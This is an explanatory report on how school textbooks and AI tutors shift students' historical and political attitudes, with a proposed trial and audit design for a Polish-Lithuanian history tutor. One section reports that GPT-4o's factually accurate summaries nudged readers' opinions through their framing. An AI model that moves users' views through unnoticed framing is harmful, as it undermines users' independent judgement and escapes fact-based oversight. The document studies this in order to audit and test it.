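| Text | Words in the old and new politics textbooks | "Election" appeared 2 times in the old books and 120 times in the new |
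| Teaching | Students' reports of class discussion, memorising and exam preparation | No significant change |
| Knowledge | Whether students knew of elections for village heads and People's Congress representatives | Clear increase |
| Attitudes | Views on officials, democracy, markets, national identity and the environment | Moved as the government wanted on the first three, but not significantly on identity or the environment |

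The reform was also supposed to encourage discussion and reduce memorising. Students noticed no such change, so the new attitudes probably came from the books' content rather than from new teaching methods.

### What school lessons do to attitudes

Provinces switched to the new books in different years, and only for pupils just entering senior high school. Pupils a year apart in the same province could therefore have entirely different textbooks. Cantoni and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University students from 29 provinces and estimated, in simplified form,

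attitude = average for the entry year + average for the province + β × (1 if the student had the new books, otherwise 0) + individual differences

The first two terms remove whatever all students of one year, or all students from one province, have in common, so β is the effect of the new books. The effect was about 10% to 20% of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers are spread) for the attitudes that changed. Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought China was more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets.

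Students in China might have given the answers they thought the government wanted, but there is some good evidence against this. Trust in banks, foreign investors and other bodies outside the government did not rise, and some students rated the police and local officials poorly. However, the students attended one of the country's best universities and had spent three years learning the books for an exam. A bilateral commission usually changes only a few paragraphs, so it should expect a smaller effect.

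Braghieri and Eichmeyer (2024), in *Learning from the Past*, found an effect that lasted much longer, in a democracy whose teachers may not impose opinions. Lower Saxony rotated the history topics for the last two years of school. Pupils who graduated in 2011 and 2012 studied communist East Germany, while those who graduated in the two years before and the two years after studied Nazi Germany. More than 2,000 of these former pupils answered a survey about twelve years after leaving school. Those who had studied East Germany still knew more about it (by 0.19 standard deviations) and supported extreme left-wing ideas slightly less (by 0.10). On average they were no more sympathetic to the extreme right, probably because every German pupil has already studied Nazism by the age of about 16. In regions where the far-right party AfD is strong, however, those who had missed the second round of lessons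 on Nazism were more sympathetic to the extreme right.

In other studies, pupils learned the material but kept their opinions, or changed them in ways nobody had planned. In *Does Knowledge of Constitutional Principles Increase Support for Civil Liberties* (2011), Green, Aronow and colleagues randomly assigned 59 American high school classes, with more than 1,000 students, to ordinary civics lessons or to extra material on constitutional rights. The students given the extra material knew more about rights afterwards but did not support them more strongly.

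In a trial with 865 pupils, a visit to the Holocaust Museum Houston raised average scores on a history test from 57% to 64%, a gain of 0.28 standard deviations. Bowen and Kisida (2019), in *Never Again*, also found more support for civil liberties (+0.17) but less religious tolerance (−0.18), and no significant change on six other measures, including empathy and donations to charity. Tolerance fell mainly among younger pupils and those whose parents had not been to college. The fall may be partly due to chance, since it was smaller when the researchers combined the survey answers differently. With nine measures, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 37% if the measures were independent.

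Taiwan is the best example of why a single study should not be trusted on its own. In 1997 its junior high schools began to teach Taiwan's history separately from China's. *Curriculum and National Identity* (Chen, Lin and Yang, 2022) compared people born just before and just after the cut-off date for the new books. At ages 18 to 23, 61% of those who had the old books called themselves only Taiwanese, and the share was 18 percentage points higher among those who had the new ones. The new books therefore changed the answers of 46% of the people who would not otherwise have called themselves only Taiwanese (18 of every 39). The median for the attitudes in the Chinese study was 8%. By about the age of 30 the gap had closed, because readers of the old books had caught up. The new books had little effect on views about independence.

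Hong and Lyu, in *Not Always a Panacea*, object that this estimate changes sign if the comparison uses a narrower range of birth dates. They studied a similar 2006 reform of senior high schools and found that it strengthened both Taiwanese and Chinese identity among pupils, who had apparently become curious about both and looked for information themselves. Their result is not very secure either, because a typical Taiwanese survey includes only about 35 people from each school year.

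### Reading an AI summary

Research on how AI affects opinions about history is much newer. For *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) recruited a roughly representative sample of 1,912 Americans. Each participant read summaries of the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work, and the Third World Liberation Front's student protests of 1968, which led universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

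Some participants read summaries from Wikipedia, and others read one of three versions written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. For the default version, the team told the model only to act as a historian and teacher, much as a school might instruct a tutor. For the liberal and conservative versions, the team gave the model matching opinions drawn from survey data. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice.

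| Summary | Average opinion (1 = extremely conservative, 5 = extremely liberal) | Difference from Wikipedia (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

Here d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. With a d of 0.14, the average reader of the default summary was about as liberal as the 56th of 100 Wikipedia readers ranked from most conservative to most liberal. Shu and colleagues describe this as a move from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one, but the shift was only a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, which is smaller than that description suggests.

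The liberal version moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts. The conservative version had a significant effect only on conservatives. The default version had no significant effect in any of the three groups, and a further analysis moderately supported there being no effect in these groups. This doesn't rule out the default version's overall effect, because small effects are hard to detect in smaller groups. If each version had the same number of readers, split equally among the three groups, a test on one group would miss a true effect of 0.14 about three times in four. The overall estimate is also uncertain, since with about 478 readers per version, the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.27. The effect of the liberal version is much more certain.

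The team tested only two events, both American and involving protest, though GPT-4o also tended to frame similar events liberally, including anti-union protests and race riots. The readers were adults who answered straight after reading. Newer models may lean more liberal, less liberal or conservative. Wikipedia isn't a neutral baseline, so the experiment can't show which text was fairer. In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Karell calls the effects "modest" but says they could add up for people who often ask chatbots for facts. This remains a guess because participants read only one pair of summaries.

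Even so, a panel should take the experiment seriously, because checking the facts would not have caught the problem. Every summary would have passed.

### Talking to a chatbot

Pupils can argue with a tutor, which might strengthen or weaken its effect. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two randomised trials with 811 and 838 Americans. Conversations with a chatbot reduced polarisation, and the effect lasted a month. Overall, they worked about as well as a fixed text or a person paid to persuade, although the chatbot did better on some measures of feelings towards the other party. Before a panel credits its tutor with an improvement, it should therefore check whether a printed text would have had the same effect.

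Effects can also fade. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a thesis at the University of Waterloo in Canada, had participants discuss free trade and legal markets for kidneys with a chatbot running on GPT-3.5, and followed them for eighteen weeks. Most of the changes in attitude lasted a week, but few lasted longer. For Karell's small effects to add up, pupils would have to return to the tutor before the previous effect wore off.

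Talking with a model can also move people towards the facts. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory and had some of them discuss it with a model instructed to debunk it. Their belief fell substantially. This is encouraging for tutors that have to answer a denier's video, but the model was told to persuade, and a tutor should be told to do that only on settled questions.

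Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 American adults hold structured conversations with a chatbot. They hypothesised that conversation reduces polarisation most when a person's opinion is unexpected for someone in their party. A history tutor could try something similar by quoting a Polish historian who criticises the Home Army and a Lithuanian historian who criticises the Lithuanian auxiliary police.

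The participants in the American experiments were all adults. One large trial took place in schools, but in mathematics. According to Constructive Dialogue Institute's *The Difference Between Generic AI and AI Designed for Dialogue* (2026), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of nearly 1,000 high school students ordinary GPT-4 for practice and others a tutor designed for teaching. In later exams without AI, the GPT-4 group did worse than students who had practised without AI, while the tutor group did about as well as those students. A panel should likewise test pupils without the tutor, so that the results reflect what pupils can do on their own.

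### A trial of a revised tutor

Suppose that the Polish-Lithuanian panel wants to know whether its instructions and agreed passages on the Home Army make any difference. It could give some pupils the tutor with them and others the same tutor without them. The number of students it needs in each group, or arm, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

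For a d of 0.14, that makes about 800 students per arm. Schools usually prefer to give a whole class the same thing, which requires far more students. Classmates share a teacher and a town, so their answers resemble each other, and the panel has to multiply the number of students by the same 1 + (m − 1)r that applies to repeated answers from a model. With classes of 25 and an r of 0.1 (the intraclass correlation, meaning that a tenth of the variation lies between classes), the multiplier is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4.

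| Effect to detect | Students per arm, assigned one by one | Students per arm, assigned by class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28, like the museum's effect on knowledge | 200 | 680 (28 classes) |
| 0.14, like the default AI summaries | 800 | 2,720 (109 classes) |
| 0.10, like the Lower Saxony effect on attitudes | 1,570 | 5,330 (214 classes) |

A textbook trial almost has to assign whole classes (the right-hand column), but the supplier of an AI tutor can switch the panel's instructions on or off for each pupil's account, even within one class. Pupils will compare answers, so some of the effect will spread to those without the instructions. The smaller trial, which assigns individual pupils, is still the better choice unless this spread removes nearly half of the difference between the groups. Assigning whole classes makes more sense if the panel also wants to test what teachers do with the revised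 material.

The two countries need separate results, because the same answer may move Polish and Lithuanian pupils in opposite directions, as Goldberg's lessons did with Jewish and Arab pupils. A combined average could then show no change even though both groups had changed. Separate results require 1,600 pupils in each country, or 3,200 in all. In Houston, only about half of the pupils with a place on a tour had both parental consent and two surveys that the researchers could match. At that rate, the panel would have to invite about 6,100 pupils to get 3,200.

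All pupils in the trial should get the same task, such as preparing a page on what the Home Army did in Lithuania. If the panel only hands out tutor accounts, perhaps half the pupils will never raise the subject. The average effect would then be half as large, and the panel would need four times as many pupils to detect it.

Asking pupils their opinions beforehand would reduce the number needed. If the earlier answers have a correlation of 0.6 with the later ones, the study would need about 510 pupils per arm instead of 800. Bowen and Kisida did not ask beforehand, because pupils who see the same questions twice may guess what the researchers want. Their control group answered the main survey before the museum visit, and the treatment group answered it afterwards. A panel could compromise by asking the first questions a month early, mixed with unrelated ones.

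### What to ask the pupils

Before the trial starts, the panel has to decide which changes it would count as success. This is easy for settled facts, since more pupils should know about the killings at both Glinciszki and Dubingiai afterwards. On the open question of how to judge the Home Army, a shift in opinion could count against the tutor. German teachers are not allowed to overwhelm their students, and a tutor that left every pupil with the same opinion would break that rule even if it were polite.

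For the open question, the panel would like to show that the tutor does *not* push students. A non-significant result doesn't show this, because the trial may just have been too small. To show that any push is smaller than 0.14 in either direction, the panel needs about 875 students per arm if the true effect is zero, which is hardly more than before.

Two other measures seem more useful than attitudes:

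- **Source criticism.** Pupils get two short wartime reports that they have not seen before and explain what each writer could have known and why the writers disagree. Markers from both countries grade the answers without knowing which tutor a pupil used. There is a precedent in the trial of Facing History and Ourselves, an American training programme for teachers, which Bowen and Kisida describe. It improved pupils' historical thinking and their tolerance of people with other views, but not their civic participation.
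- **An accurate account of the other side's view.** A Polish pupil writes 100 words on how a Lithuanian might see the Home Army, and a Lithuanian pupil does the reverse. Readers from the other country then judge whether they recognise their own view. The pupil need not agree with it.

The second measure matters more when pupils work alone with a tutor. A researcher who studies AI advice told Education Week (2026) that chatbot users "are not really taking the perspective of the others as much".

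The panel should also have pupils write down what they already believe before they start. Porat (2004), in *It's Not Written Here, But This is What Happened*, did this with eleven Israeli high school students before they read a textbook's account of a bloody clash between Jews and Arabs in 1920. Eleven students are far too few for averages, but comparing a few dozen such accounts with what the same pupils write later would help the panel see which family stories they still repeat after the lesson.

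Pupils should take all these tests without the tutor, once right after the task, again a month later, and again at the end of the school year. The most pupils will be missing from the last round, and it is the most likely to show no effect, but an effect that lasts only one afternoon is of little use to a ministry.

### When the model changes

A trial like this takes most of a school year, and the supplier may replace the model soon after the panel publishes. Shu and colleagues point out that hidden bias may vary from one model to another. The panel can't repeat a trial with thousands of pupils for every update, so it has to repeat the audit each time and run new trials only for large changes.

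After auditing the supplier's test copy of each new version, the panel should audit the version again in its first week of use, in case the test copy was set up differently. If 95% of the old version's answers mentioned the killings at Dubingiai, the panel would need about 140 independent answers from each version in each language to have an 80% chance of noticing a drop to 85%. If the drop is real, the update should wait.

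Changes in framing are harder to count than missing facts. The panel can give readers from both countries the old and new answers, unlabelled and in random order, and ask which side each answer favours. If the readers notice a shift even though all the facts are still there, the old trial's results no longer apply to the tutor that pupils are using. The panel would then repeat the trial before the next school year, perhaps with only the test on opinions.
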